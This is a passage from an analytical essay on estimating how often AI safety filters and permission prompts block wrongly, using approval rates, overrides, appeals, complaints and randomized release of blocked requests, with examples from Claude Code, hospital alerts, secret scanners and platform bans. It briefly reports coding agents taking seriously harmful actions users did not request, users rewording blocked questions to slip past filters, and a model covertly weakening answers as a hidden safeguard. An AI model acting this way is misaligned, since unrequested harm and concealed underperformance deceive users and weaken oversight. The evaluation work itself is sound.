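The company's data from real use support the experiment's finding, though less clearly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which could explain part of the gap. But manual approval does seem to let some serious harm through in real use too.

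### How much one approval proves

An approval is evidence that an action was safe only if people approve safe actions more often than dangerous ones. In terms of odds,

odds of safety after approval = odds before × (share of safe actions approved) / (share of dangerous actions approved).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so the ratio is at most 1 / 0.864, or 1.16, even if people approve every safe action. Suppose the operator was 90% confident that an action was safe before the user saw it, which is odds of 9 to 1. An approval raises those odds to at most 10.4 to 1, or about 91%. After 50 or more prompts, the ratio is at most 1.05, so an approval raises the operator's confidence from 90% to at most 90.5%.

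If each approval multiplies the odds by 1.16, the operator would need 17 people to approve an action independently before its confidence rose from 90% to 99%. Seventeen approvals from one person would be much weaker evidence, because someone who didn't read the first prompt probably didn't read the others.

The result depends on the testers being typical. If real users approved only about 43% of dangerous commands, half the testers' rate, the ratio could be as high as 2.3 and the operator's confidence could rise to 95%. That would be useful, but one action in 20 would still be unsafe.

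A refusal is stronger evidence. If users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and at most about 3% of safe ones, a refusal multiplies the odds of danger by at least 4.5, which raises a 10% chance of danger to about a third. This estimate is rough because it combines data from testers and real users. People also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

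Suppose the invented operator turned its 1,500 monthly blocks into warnings that users could dismiss. If users dismissed 97% of the 700 mistaken warnings and 86.4% of the 800 correct ones, the log would show about 679 + 691 = 1,370 overrides. Counting every override as a false positive would give almost twice the true number. About 49.6% of the overridden requests would be legitimate, compared with 46.7% of all 1,500, so an override would be only weak evidence that a request was legitimate. The 130 warnings that users obeyed would be stronger evidence, because about 109 of them would be correct.

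Correcting the 1,370 with the formula for reviewers who make mistakes would magnify any error in the override rate more than ninefold, because these users have a *J* of only 0.97 − 0.864 = 0.106.

Chat filters have a further problem, because the person who decides whether to override the filter is also the person under suspicion. A developer who approves a destructive command may lose their own files, so they have some reason to be careful. Someone who wants malware from a chatbot will dismiss any warning they can. If every attacker dismissed the warning and a tenth of legitimate users gave up, an override would be slight evidence that the request broke the policy.

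### Why people approve without looking

Anthropic attributes careless approvals to "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. An operator would be wrong to read their repeated approvals as a sign of trust or a preference for fewer checks.

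Developers who are careful in general don't seem much less likely to approve agent actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Of the developers who knew of at least one security incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This association remained after an adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more. The data are self-reported, and the sample wasn't representative.

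Some prompts give too little information for anyone to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it authorizes whatever code the script contains. This may be why the developers in Wu's survey who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, less often approved destructive commands and three other types of action.

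Reviewers can also become readier to approve over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so they weren't just becoming more lenient about everything. But the agents may have improved during those seven months, in which case it was reasonable to approve more and comment less. Similarly, a rise in an operator's override rate could mean that the filter is making more mistakes or that people are reading less.

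Habit doesn't fully explain overrides in every setting. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked more than 6,000 people for their reasons just as a real warning appeared in their browser. People gave many reasons, which depended on the context, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. Frequency may explain the difference from coding agents. Most people rarely see a full-page browser warning, while a developer may get dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day.

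### When the warning and the override are both right

Hospitals have a longer record of overrides than AI companies do. Their prescribing software warns doctors about doses, allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and researchers can later compare a doctor's decision with the patient's file. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of the alerts, and experts judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For warnings about drug combinations alone, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. These results vary too much to give the operator of an AI filter a standard rate for converting overrides into false positives.

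Even an appropriate override doesn't prove that the software misapplied its rules. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two Saudi hospitals where doctors overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. Pharmacists checked 307 of the overridden alerts and found that 80% had followed the software's rules and that 79% of the overrides were right for the patient. So in about 60% or more of the cases, the doctor must have been right to override an alert that worked as designed. For example, a doctor who combines tablets of different strengths to make up nine milligrams of warfarin can set off several warnings about duplicate drugs and is right to ignore them. In the terms used for filters, such an alert is correct when judged against the policy but an error when judged against the world.

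*Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) describes a software company with a tool much like push protection. Over a year, the company's developers bypassed 51.4% of the tool's warnings. The researchers wrote to 451 people who had bypassed a warning in the previous week, and 113 replied. About half said the tool had flagged something that wasn't a secret or that they hadn't introduced. Another 36% said it was a real credential, and 14% of all respondents didn't intend to remove it.

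Some of those developers said that the credential only protected a test system, although company policy also forbids storing test credentials in code. Others said they faced a deadline or didn't know how to fix the problem. If these explanations are accurate, which nobody checked, counting every bypass as a false positive would give roughly twice the true number.

Tool makers expect people to bypass some correct blocks. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) gives the example of a programmer who has to fix an outage quickly and will deal with the secret later. Microsoft's *Examine GitHub Push Protection* also accepts a bypass when a team is moving old code and plans to remove its secrets separately.

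### The reasons people give

Stated reasons often don't separate mistaken warnings from correct ones that somebody chose to ignore, because people pick whatever gets them past the screen. In the Saudi hospitals, doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.4%, which records only that an override took place. They typed a reason in fewer than one case in 200, and Alsaidan and colleagues found that 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

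The choices can also push people towards blaming the filter. If a programmer tells GitHub that a block was a false positive, the resulting alert is already closed, whereas choosing "I'll fix it later" leaves it open. A busy programmer who uploads a real password therefore has less to deal with afterwards if they call it a false positive.

Many of the reasons people give for overriding an alert describe what they intend to do next, which doesn't mean that the alert was wrong. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Of 742 overrides, 650 came with a promise to repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or discuss the matter with the patient.

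Some of the reasons people give for an override can be checked later. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, read the records of patients whose doctors had overridden a warning about a drug combination. In 121 appropriate overrides, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the records showed that only 43 (35.5%) did. In 78 cases, the doctor said that the patient had already tolerated the combination, and in 63 of these the patient had been on the newer drug long enough to support this.

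Override reasons seem more useful for finding faults than for counting them. *Why do users override alerts?* describes using a language model to summarize doctors' comments so that hospitals can improve their alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports, for example, that a reminder meant for staff admitting a patient also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record. A few comments could expose a fault like that even if most of the others were nonsense.

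### False positives that leave no override

People also obey mistaken warnings, and an override count misses those cases. Rahman and colleagues made their survey anonymous because some developers in the pilot worried that they would be blamed for introducing vulnerabilities. A programmer who knows that a bypass will trigger an email to the administrators may delete a harmless string instead. At the company in the study, developers removed the flagged text after 26.2% of warnings and abandoned the upload after 22.4%. Some of those warnings may have been false alarms, but the survey went only to people who had bypassed a warning.

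The log may also count an alert as obeyed when the doctor later prescribed the drug anyway. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewed 382 drug alerts from a Seoul emergency department. According to the log, doctors had overridden 200 and obeyed 182. But in many of the 182 cases, the doctor had cancelled the order and then prescribed the same drug to the same patient within 48 hours. Counting those cases as overrides raised the total to 355.

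This probably helps explain another result from the same study. Reviewers judged the alert clinically relevant in 7% of the cases logged as overrides and 7.7% of those logged as obeyed, so the log entry was almost useless for telling whether the alert was right. The study also looked only at alerts that doctors often overrode, which left little room for a difference between the two rates. Chat filter logs have a similar gap, because when a user rewords a blocked question and gets an answer, the log records only one block and one ordinary request.

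Some filters offer no override, often for their strictest rules. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In the American clinics that Slight and colleagues studied, a doctor who got the most serious kind of alert had to stop one of the two drugs before going on. Rules like these record no overrides, so an operator who judged rules by their override rates would find no wrong blocks, even if there were many.

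A missing prompt has the same effect. Anthropic says 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions begin in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The 97% approval rate leaves out those sessions and every action that an allow rule let through.

### Warnings that people heed

Overrides of browser warnings are better evidence than overrides in Claude Code. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt collected data on more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through between 7.2% and 23.2% of the warnings about malware and phishing. Nearly all of those warnings were correct, so these rates are close to the share of dangerous cases that people override, which is needed to calculate the likelihood ratio.

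| Warning | Dangerous cases overridden | Highest likelihood ratio | 90% confidence rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 1.05 | 90.5% |
| Claude Code testers, all | 86.4% | 1.16 | 91.2% |
| Claude Code testers, early in a session | about 83% | 1.20 | 91.6% |
| Chrome malware warning | 23.2% | 4.3 | 97.5% |
| Firefox malware warning | 7.2% | 13.9 | 99.2% |

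An override is therefore stronger evidence of a false alarm when people normally obey the warning. The operator still has to consider how likely a false alarm was to begin with. If only one malware warning in 1,000 were false (an invented figure), a click through Firefox's warning would raise the chance of a false alarm to at most 1.4%, so nearly everyone who clicked through would still be visiting a dangerous site.

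Override rates also depend on how the software handles repeat visits. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's, perhaps partly because Firefox remembers an exception by default, while Chrome at that time asked again on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's hypothetical example, someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning has an override rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. An operator that compares two filters by their overrides should therefore count each person once per problem.

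### Getting more out of overrides

The simplest improvement is to audit a random sample of all users' overrides in the same way as a sample of blocks, along with some warnings that people obeyed. Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of the overrides they sampled appropriate, but they drew eight from each of the 62 doctors who overrode most often, so the figure may not apply to other doctors.

A second person can also review overrides as they happen. GitHub lets companies require approval for each bypass, and GitHub's *Metrics for push protection bypass requests* (2024) describes a page that shows the number of requests in each state and the average time a review takes. A reviewer's decision should be better evidence than the programmer's own click, unless the reviewer also starts approving out of habit.

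Seeded tests measure the share of dangerous cases that people approve, which ordinary logs can't show. The operator occasionally replaces the text of a prompt with a dangerous command, as Anthropic's vendor did, and makes sure nothing runs, whatever the user answers. It takes many tests to learn much about one person. Someone who refuses all ten seeded commands could still be approving up to 26% of dangerous ones, by the same calculation as for a sample with no false positives. With 30 refusals out of 30, the limit is about 10%. So an operator will usually have to pool results from similar users, such as everyone on one team or everyone who has already answered 50 prompts that day.

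With those results, the operator can give each override a weight. Suppose one group approves 97% of safe actions and 20% of seeded dangerous ones, and another approves 99% and 98%. An approval from the first group has a likelihood ratio of 4.85 and raises 90% confidence that an action is safe to about 98%. An approval from the second has a ratio of 1.01 and leaves confidence at about 90%. The operator can also weight each stated reason by how often it holds up when somebody checks. In the clinics, "patient has already tolerated combination" would deserve more weight than "will monitor as recommended".

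How often a person overrides is a poor substitute for such a record. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* compared the 25 doctors who most often overrode kidney-related drug alerts with the others. The 25 overrode 95.0% of their alerts, compared with 78.9% for the others, but their overrides were only slightly less likely to be appropriate. At Rahman's software company, 20% of the developers who had received a warning accounted for 85% of the potential secrets that got through. Some of these developers may be careless, while others may work on test code that keeps setting off false alarms. If the operator ignored its most frequent overriders, it could lose evidence from the people who know most about the filter's mistakes.

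## Appeals and complaints as evidence

A user who can't override a block may still be able to appeal by asking the operator to reconsider. A successful appeal should be better evidence of a false block than an override is, because appealing takes more effort than clicking through a warning and someone is supposed to review the case. But few people appeal, and those who do may differ from everyone else the filter blocked.

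### From the block to the decision

Suppose the invented operator receives 60 appeals against the month's 1,500 blocks. The other cases drop out at several stages before an appeal. All the figures below the first row are invented.

| Stage | False blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks the request | 700 | 800 |
| The user notices | 600 | 700 |
| The user knows that an appeal is possible | 240 | 280 |
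| The user thinks it worthwhile | 60 | 30 |
| The user files it | 40 | 20 |
| The operator reverses the block | 40 | 0 |

People can miss the reason for a block even when a message states it. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) studied people whom moderators had banned from r/pics, a picture-sharing community on Reddit. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed an appeal form said they didn't know why they had been banned, although the ban message had told them.

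The next obstacle is finding out how to appeal. Anthropic's help page on appeals offers a form for banned accounts, which users must log in to the banned account to open. It also gives an email address for contesting warnings and describes a review button for organizations on hold. It lists no appeal for a single blocked message.

Many users who know about appeals will still not bother. Rewording a blocked question takes seconds, while an answer to an appeal may take days or weeks, too late to help a student with homework. Those who do appeal may never have their case reviewed by someone with the full text, some knowledge of the subject and enough time. Under Reddit's ordinary process, the r/pics moderators responded to only 60% of appeals.

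### What the overturn rate measures

The overturn rate is the share of decided appeals that reverse the original decision. Let θ be the false share of blocks, as before, *u* the share of unjustly blocked users who appeal, and *r* the share of rightly blocked users who appeal. If the operator decides every appeal correctly,

overturn rate = *u*θ / [ *u*θ + *r*(1 − θ) ].

In the example, *u* is 40 out of 700, or 5.7%, and *r* is 20 out of 800, or 2.5%. The overturn rate is 67%, although only 47% of the blocks were wrong, because wrongly blocked users were more than twice as likely to appeal.

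The operator sees only the 60 appeals and the 40 reversals. If the reversals were right, there were at least 40 false blocks. If the operator extrapolates the 67% to all 1,500 blocks, it gets 1,000. The true number is 700, but nothing in the appeal data points to it, because the answer depends on the ratio of *u* to *r*:

| How much likelier wronged users are to appeal | False share of blocks | False blocks |
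|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 80% | 1,200 |
| Equally likely | 67% | 1,000 |
| About 2.3 times as likely | 47% | 700 |
| 5 times as likely | 29% | 430 |
| 10 times as likely | 17% | 250 |

Users wrongly blocked by an AI filter may not appeal more often than those rightly blocked, even though they have a better case. A student who gets a puzzling refusal may just ask another chatbot, while someone who makes money from phishing emails has a good reason to keep trying.

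The minimum of 40 also depends on reviewers deciding correctly. At the error rates assumed earlier, reviewers recognise 95% of legitimate requests and wrongly pass 10% of violating ones. They would typically reverse 38 of the 40 false blocks and 2 of the 20 correct ones, so the total would still be 40, but two of the reversals would be mistakes.

### Anthropic's account bans

Anthropic publishes figures on banned accounts twice a year. For July to December 2025, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans. For January to June 2026, it reported 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans.

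| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

If every reversal in 2026 was correct and no other bans were wrong, 0.4% of the bans were wrong. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the share was about 11%, or 1.2 million accounts. The published figures are consistent with both estimates and anything in between.

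Neither end of this range is a firm limit. Some of the 42,000 reversals may have been acts of leniency, in which case fewer than 0.4% of the bans may have been wrong. If reviewers recognised only half of the wrongful bans they reviewed, the extrapolated share would be 21%. The extrapolation would also be too low if wrongly banned users were less likely to appeal than others. Anthropic's figure of 398,000 counts appeals received, which may include some it had not yet decided. If half were undecided, the overturn rate among decided appeals would also be 21%.

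The tripling of the rate between the two periods is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned nearly eight times as many accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. Some of the reversals in 2026 may also have come from appeals filed in 2025. The mix of bans could have changed too. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and signing up from an unsupported location. A wrongful ban over location may be much easier to prove than one over usage, since the user could send proof of address.

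We can infer little from these figures about how often Anthropic's filters wrongly block messages. A ban may follow many violations or none. It also affects the user far more than one refused answer, so people have more reason to contest it.

### Who appeals

Atreja and colleagues ran a field experiment that shows how much the overturn rate depends on who appeals. For four months in 2022, they randomly assigned people who appealed a ban from r/pics to one of two groups. Moderators saw the first group's appeals immediately. The second group first had to fill in a form about their behaviour and the community's rules, which took a median of just under five minutes.

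| | Ordinary appeal | Appeal with form |
|---|---|---|
| People who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Share of visible appeals granted | 11% | 32% |

Random assignment should have given the two groups about equally good cases, yet the overturn rate nearly tripled. If moderators applied the same standard to both groups, about 48 of the 442 people in the second group would have succeeded without the form. On that assumption, 87% of the people with a winning case completed the form, compared with 23% of the others. Only 8.7% of people whose first message was abusive completed it.

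The form may still have put off some people who deserved to succeed. The difference between 48 and 42 could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out the form having cut successful appeals by as much as 40%. Atreja and colleagues point out that the English form may have been harder for people whose first language isn't English.

Users are probably also more likely to appeal when they have more to lose. Content ID, YouTube's automatic copyright system, compares uploaded videos with files that rights holders supply. Rights holders usually respond to a match by collecting the video's advertising revenue rather than removing the video. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders disputed 0.51% of these claims. When rights holders used a web form to have a video removed, uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals.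 Some of this gap may come from worse requests, since YouTube considered more than 6% of web-form requests likely to be abusive. But uploaders also have more reason to contest the loss of a video than the loss of some advertising revenue.

Even within Content ID, the dispute rate varies with the kind of claim. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* gives a rate of 1.13% for manual claims and 0.54% for automatic ones. Manual claims may be wrong more often, or they may annoy uploaders more.

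An AI operator could run its own version of the Reddit experiment by showing a one-click appeal button to a random half of blocked users. If many more blocks were correctly reversed in that half than in the other, the ordinary appeal procedure must have been missing false blocks.

### Reversals that don't prove a mistake

The formula assumes that a reversal means the original decision was wrong, but operators also reverse decisions for other reasons. In the Reddit experiment, moderators often wanted to know whether the banned user now understood the rules and would follow them. One moderator said that a promise to follow the rules was enough to lift a ban, so a ban that was later lifted may still have been correct when it was imposed.

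YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a Content ID claim expires if the rights holder doesn't respond to an uploader's dispute within 30 days. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* counts both these expired claims and those the rights holder voluntarily gave up as decided in the uploader's favour. In 2025 uploaders won 67% of disputes. Applying that rate to all 2.5 billion claims that year would mean about 1.7 billion were wrong, which is hard to believe. Counting only the disputes that uploaders won gives 8.7 million.

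The largest body of appeal data comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets users challenge a platform's decision first with the platform and then before an independent dispute body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed internally. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which tallies the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, finds that platforms reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million decided complaints. It calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate" that the law provides. That description seems too generous, because the rate covers only decisions that users contested.

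Reversal rates also differ widely between companies, which is another reason for caution. YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of complaints, TikTok in 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN in 93.5%. SHEIN may well make more mistakes, but a shop might also restore a listing once the seller sends missing paperwork. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. The underlying data aren't very reliable either. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, found problems with consistency and completeness at all eight platforms they examined. Some platforms had given the EU conflicting information through its two reporting systems.

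Independent dispute bodies should give a better second opinion. They decided 85.5% of cases against the platform in the second half of 2025, but most of those decisions were probably not based on the content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in 72% of its decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, the platform had failed to send the disputed content, so the user won by default. The Centre ruled against platforms in 88% of decisions including those defaults, and in 59% of decisions where its staff could examine the content.

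Even the 59% is the wrong figure for false positives, because most of the cases behind it concerned content that a platform had left up, where a ruling against the platform means it missed a violation. The Centre overturned 52% of nearly 600 decisions to remove content. It also received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but could review fewer than 150, and overturned 35% of those.

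User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has a similar record. Eder and Russo, who work there, report with colleagues in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. But in disputes about restricted content where the platform should have supplied the material, 66% of decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user. When User Rights did carry out a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment 72.1% of the time. That is still high, but few disputes get this far, as platforms decided about 3,000 internal complaints for every dispute that users took to an outside body.

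An AI operator can avoid some confusion about what reversals show by recording why it reversed each block. For instance, an operator that keeps no copy of a customer's messages may restore access because it can't defend the block. That may be fair to the customer, but the reversal shouldn't count as a proven false positive.

Appeals include the user's own explanation, which sampled review lacks. A penetration tester can attach the contract that authorised a break-in, which a reviewer reading the log would never see. The Reddit moderators said the form gave them context they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Explanations can be false, so the operator has to check the ones that matter.

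### How systematic mistakes came to light

In 2026 two companies had to explain wrongful bans after users complained in public. The first was the chat service Discord. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reports that Discord had banned more than 8,000 users over harmless pictures with grid patterns, such as chessboards and screenshots of the game Minecraft. Its software compares uploaded images with known illegal material and had mistaken the grids for matches. One user said a Minecraft screenshot had led Discord to permanently suspend their account for child sexual abuse material.

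Discord expects this kind of matching to produce false alarms, so the software is meant to hold the upload until a person has checked it. According to *Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行* (楊, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the company's statement, two bugs broke this safeguard. One made the software ban the account immediately instead of pausing the upload. The other kept the ban in place after a reviewer had cleared the image.

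Discord's staff had therefore already judged many of these images harmless. A daily count of banned accounts whose images had passed review would have exposed the fault within days, without any appeals. Instead, the fault lasted from May until early July. Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, also puts the number of wrongful bans at about 8,200.

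Dellinger writes that the problem got the company's attention after about 200 bans in one weekend. But the 8,200 bans since May average more than 120 a day, so that weekend was no worse than usual. Apparently, users had started comparing their cases in public. A ban over a chessboard looks like a freak error to a single user, or to a reviewer handling a single appeal. The pattern appears only when someone compares it with other bans, such as those over a spreadsheet and a Minecraft inventory.

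Meta's case shows what can happen when appeals don't work as a check. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in March the company gave AI more power to decide which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, appealed against the deletion of her accounts. Meta rejected the appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

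If the AI that reviews appeals makes the same mistakes as the AI that bans accounts, it will reject valid appeals and the overturn rate will be low. An operator could easily mistake that low rate for evidence that the bans are accurate. Meta says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says that older tools had banned the five accounts the New York Times raised with it. Whether the 13% figure is meaningful depends on who decided what counted as a mistake.

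Press coverage is a poor sample too. Athenia Rodney, one of the people in Constantin's article, recovered her accounts only after the Times intervened. Hackers had taken over the accounts, and Meta had deleted them for alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, the system may have classified it correctly even though Meta punished the wrong person. Rodney couldn't have taken the dispute to Appeals Centre Europe even if she had lived in the EU, because the Centre accepts no cases about hacked accounts or child abuse material.

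### Safeguards that users couldn't see

People can't contest an intervention they don't know about. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety, described one group of safeguards that worked differently from the rest. If Fable 5 detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building infrastructure for training large models, it would still answer, but less effectively, which the card described as "not visible to the user". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

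AI researchers and developers objected within hours, and some called the policy "secret sabotage". By the next day, Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make these safeguards visible. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The critics had learned of the safeguards from the system card and complained about the policy. Users could hardly have reported individual mistakes, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary bad one. In the hypothetical month, the safeguards would affect 300 requests, or 0.03% of traffic. Even if every intervention were wrong, the operator would receive no appeals. It might get more thumbs-down ratings, but its engineers would probably blame the model.

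One argument for hiding a safeguard is that an attacker who sees a block learns that the last attempt failed and that a new wording might work. But users can't appeal interventions they don't know about, so an operator that hides a safeguard loses appeals as a source of evidence. The operator can still log interventions and have reviewers judge a random sample, but it needs to do more of this review than it would for a visible safeguard.

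### Complaints and thumbs-down ratings

Most people who are unhappy with a block never appeal, but some click a thumbs-down button or complain on social media. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, wrote at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy". Such a complaint from even a new employee is decent evidence that the filter blocked too much, but it doesn't show how often this happened.

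Thumbs-down ratings are more numerous but noisier. Suppose users in the example give a thumbs-down to 0.5% of ordinary answers and 10% of blocks. The operator would receive about 5,000 ratings for ordinary answers and 150 for blocks, so the total would be almost useless for judging the filter. The 150 are more useful on their own, but people also dislike correct refusals. The formula for the overturn rate applies here too, with *u* and *r* as the shares of wrongly and rightly blocked users who click the button.

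Changes in the ratings over time are easier to interpret than their level. If thumbs-downs for one rule jump from 10 to 25 per 100 blocks after an update, and thumbs-downs for other rules stay the same, the update probably broke something. The operator can then have reviewers judge a random sample of that rule's blocks.

The number of complaints is a weaker signal, because it also rises with publicity and with easier ways to complain. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Between those months, it began accepting cases about Instagram and about suspended accounts, and it attributes the record month to strong engagement from user groups. Anthropic similarly attributes its slow replies, on its help page, to a recent launch and a rise in email. A launch can bring more false blocks, but it also brings more users, who would send more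 complaints even if the filter were no worse.

### Coordinated and dishonest appeals

Appeals take little effort to file, so people file them even without a good case. Suppose an operator correctly blocks a group's malware requests, and the group adds 100 appeals to those already filed. If reviewers reject all 100, the overturn rate falls from 67% to 25%, and extrapolating it to all blocks gives 375 false blocks instead of 1,000. The minimum of 40 false blocks stays the same. But if reviewers wrongly grant ten of the new appeals, that minimum is no longer reliable, and the group gets some of what it wanted. The damage is greater if the operator also tunes its filter on appeals.

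Counting invalid appeals can have a similar effect. Automattic's *Report Appeals* covers appeals on the blogging site Tumblr against decisions on users' reports. Of 161 appeals, 159 were invalid, two failed and none succeeded. Because the site decided only two valid appeals, the true overturn rate could be as high as 78%, by the same calculation as for a sample with no false positives. Dividing zero by all 161 appeals would instead suggest that the site hardly ever gets these decisions wrong.

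An operator can reduce this noise by counting only one appeal per person for each problem and by looking for batches of near-identical text. Near-identical appeals can still be honest. For example, thousands of Discord users could truthfully have sent the same message about a picture of a grid.

Penalties for baseless complaints are riskier. The Digital Services Act lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file them, and the large platforms did so 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025. YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of these suspensions, more than one for every five complaints it decided. It also reversed its decisions in response to fewer complaints than any other large service in the tally. YouTube may receive more baseless complaints, but a platform that wrongly rejected valid complaints and then suspended people for filing them would have similar figures.

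## Letting a random share of blocked requests through

Reviewers, users and people who appeal can say whether they think a block was wrong, but they can't see what would have happened without it. An operator can find out by letting through a random share of the requests it would otherwise block. A payment company and a lender have tested their decisions this way. The method is riskier and often less informative for an AI filter, which limits where an operator should use it.

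### From 150 released requests to an estimate

Suppose the invented operator releases 10% of its blocked requests. Whenever the filter flags a request for blocking, the system draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.1, the request goes ahead as if the filter had allowed it. Otherwise, the user gets the usual block. Either way, the system logs the filter's score, the filter's original decision, the release probability and whether it released the request.

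Over the month, the system releases 150 of the 1,500 blocked requests, and 68 of them turn out to be legitimate. Each released request represents ten blocked ones, so the estimate is 680 false blocks, close to the true 700.

The general formula allows each request its own release probability. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if blocked request *i* is legitimate and 0 if it isn't, let *p*ᵢ be its release probability, and let *R*ᵢ be 1 if the system releases it and 0 otherwise. Then

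estimated false blocks = Σ *R*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ.

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and Pinterest uses it to correct its uneven samples. Since *R*ᵢ equals 1 with probability *p*ᵢ, each term averages out to *y*ᵢ, and the sum to the true number of false blocks. This holds regardless of who sent the requests or how good the filter is, as long as every blocked request has some chance of release and the operator knows that chance. *Affordable Uplift*, a 2019 paper on controlled experiments, points out that whoever sets the probability doesn't have to estimate it, which removes a source of error that affects weighting of historical data.

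The variance follows from the same setup. *R*ᵢ has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), and dividing *R*ᵢ by *p*ᵢ divides its variance by *p*ᵢ². If the draws are independent,

variance = Σ *y*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ.

The operator doesn't know *y*ᵢ for the requests it kept blocking, so it estimates this sum from the released ones, as Σ *R*ᵢ*y*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ². In the example, that is 68 × 0.9 / 0.01 = 6,120. The standard error is the square root of this, about 78, which gives a 95% interval of about 527 to 833.

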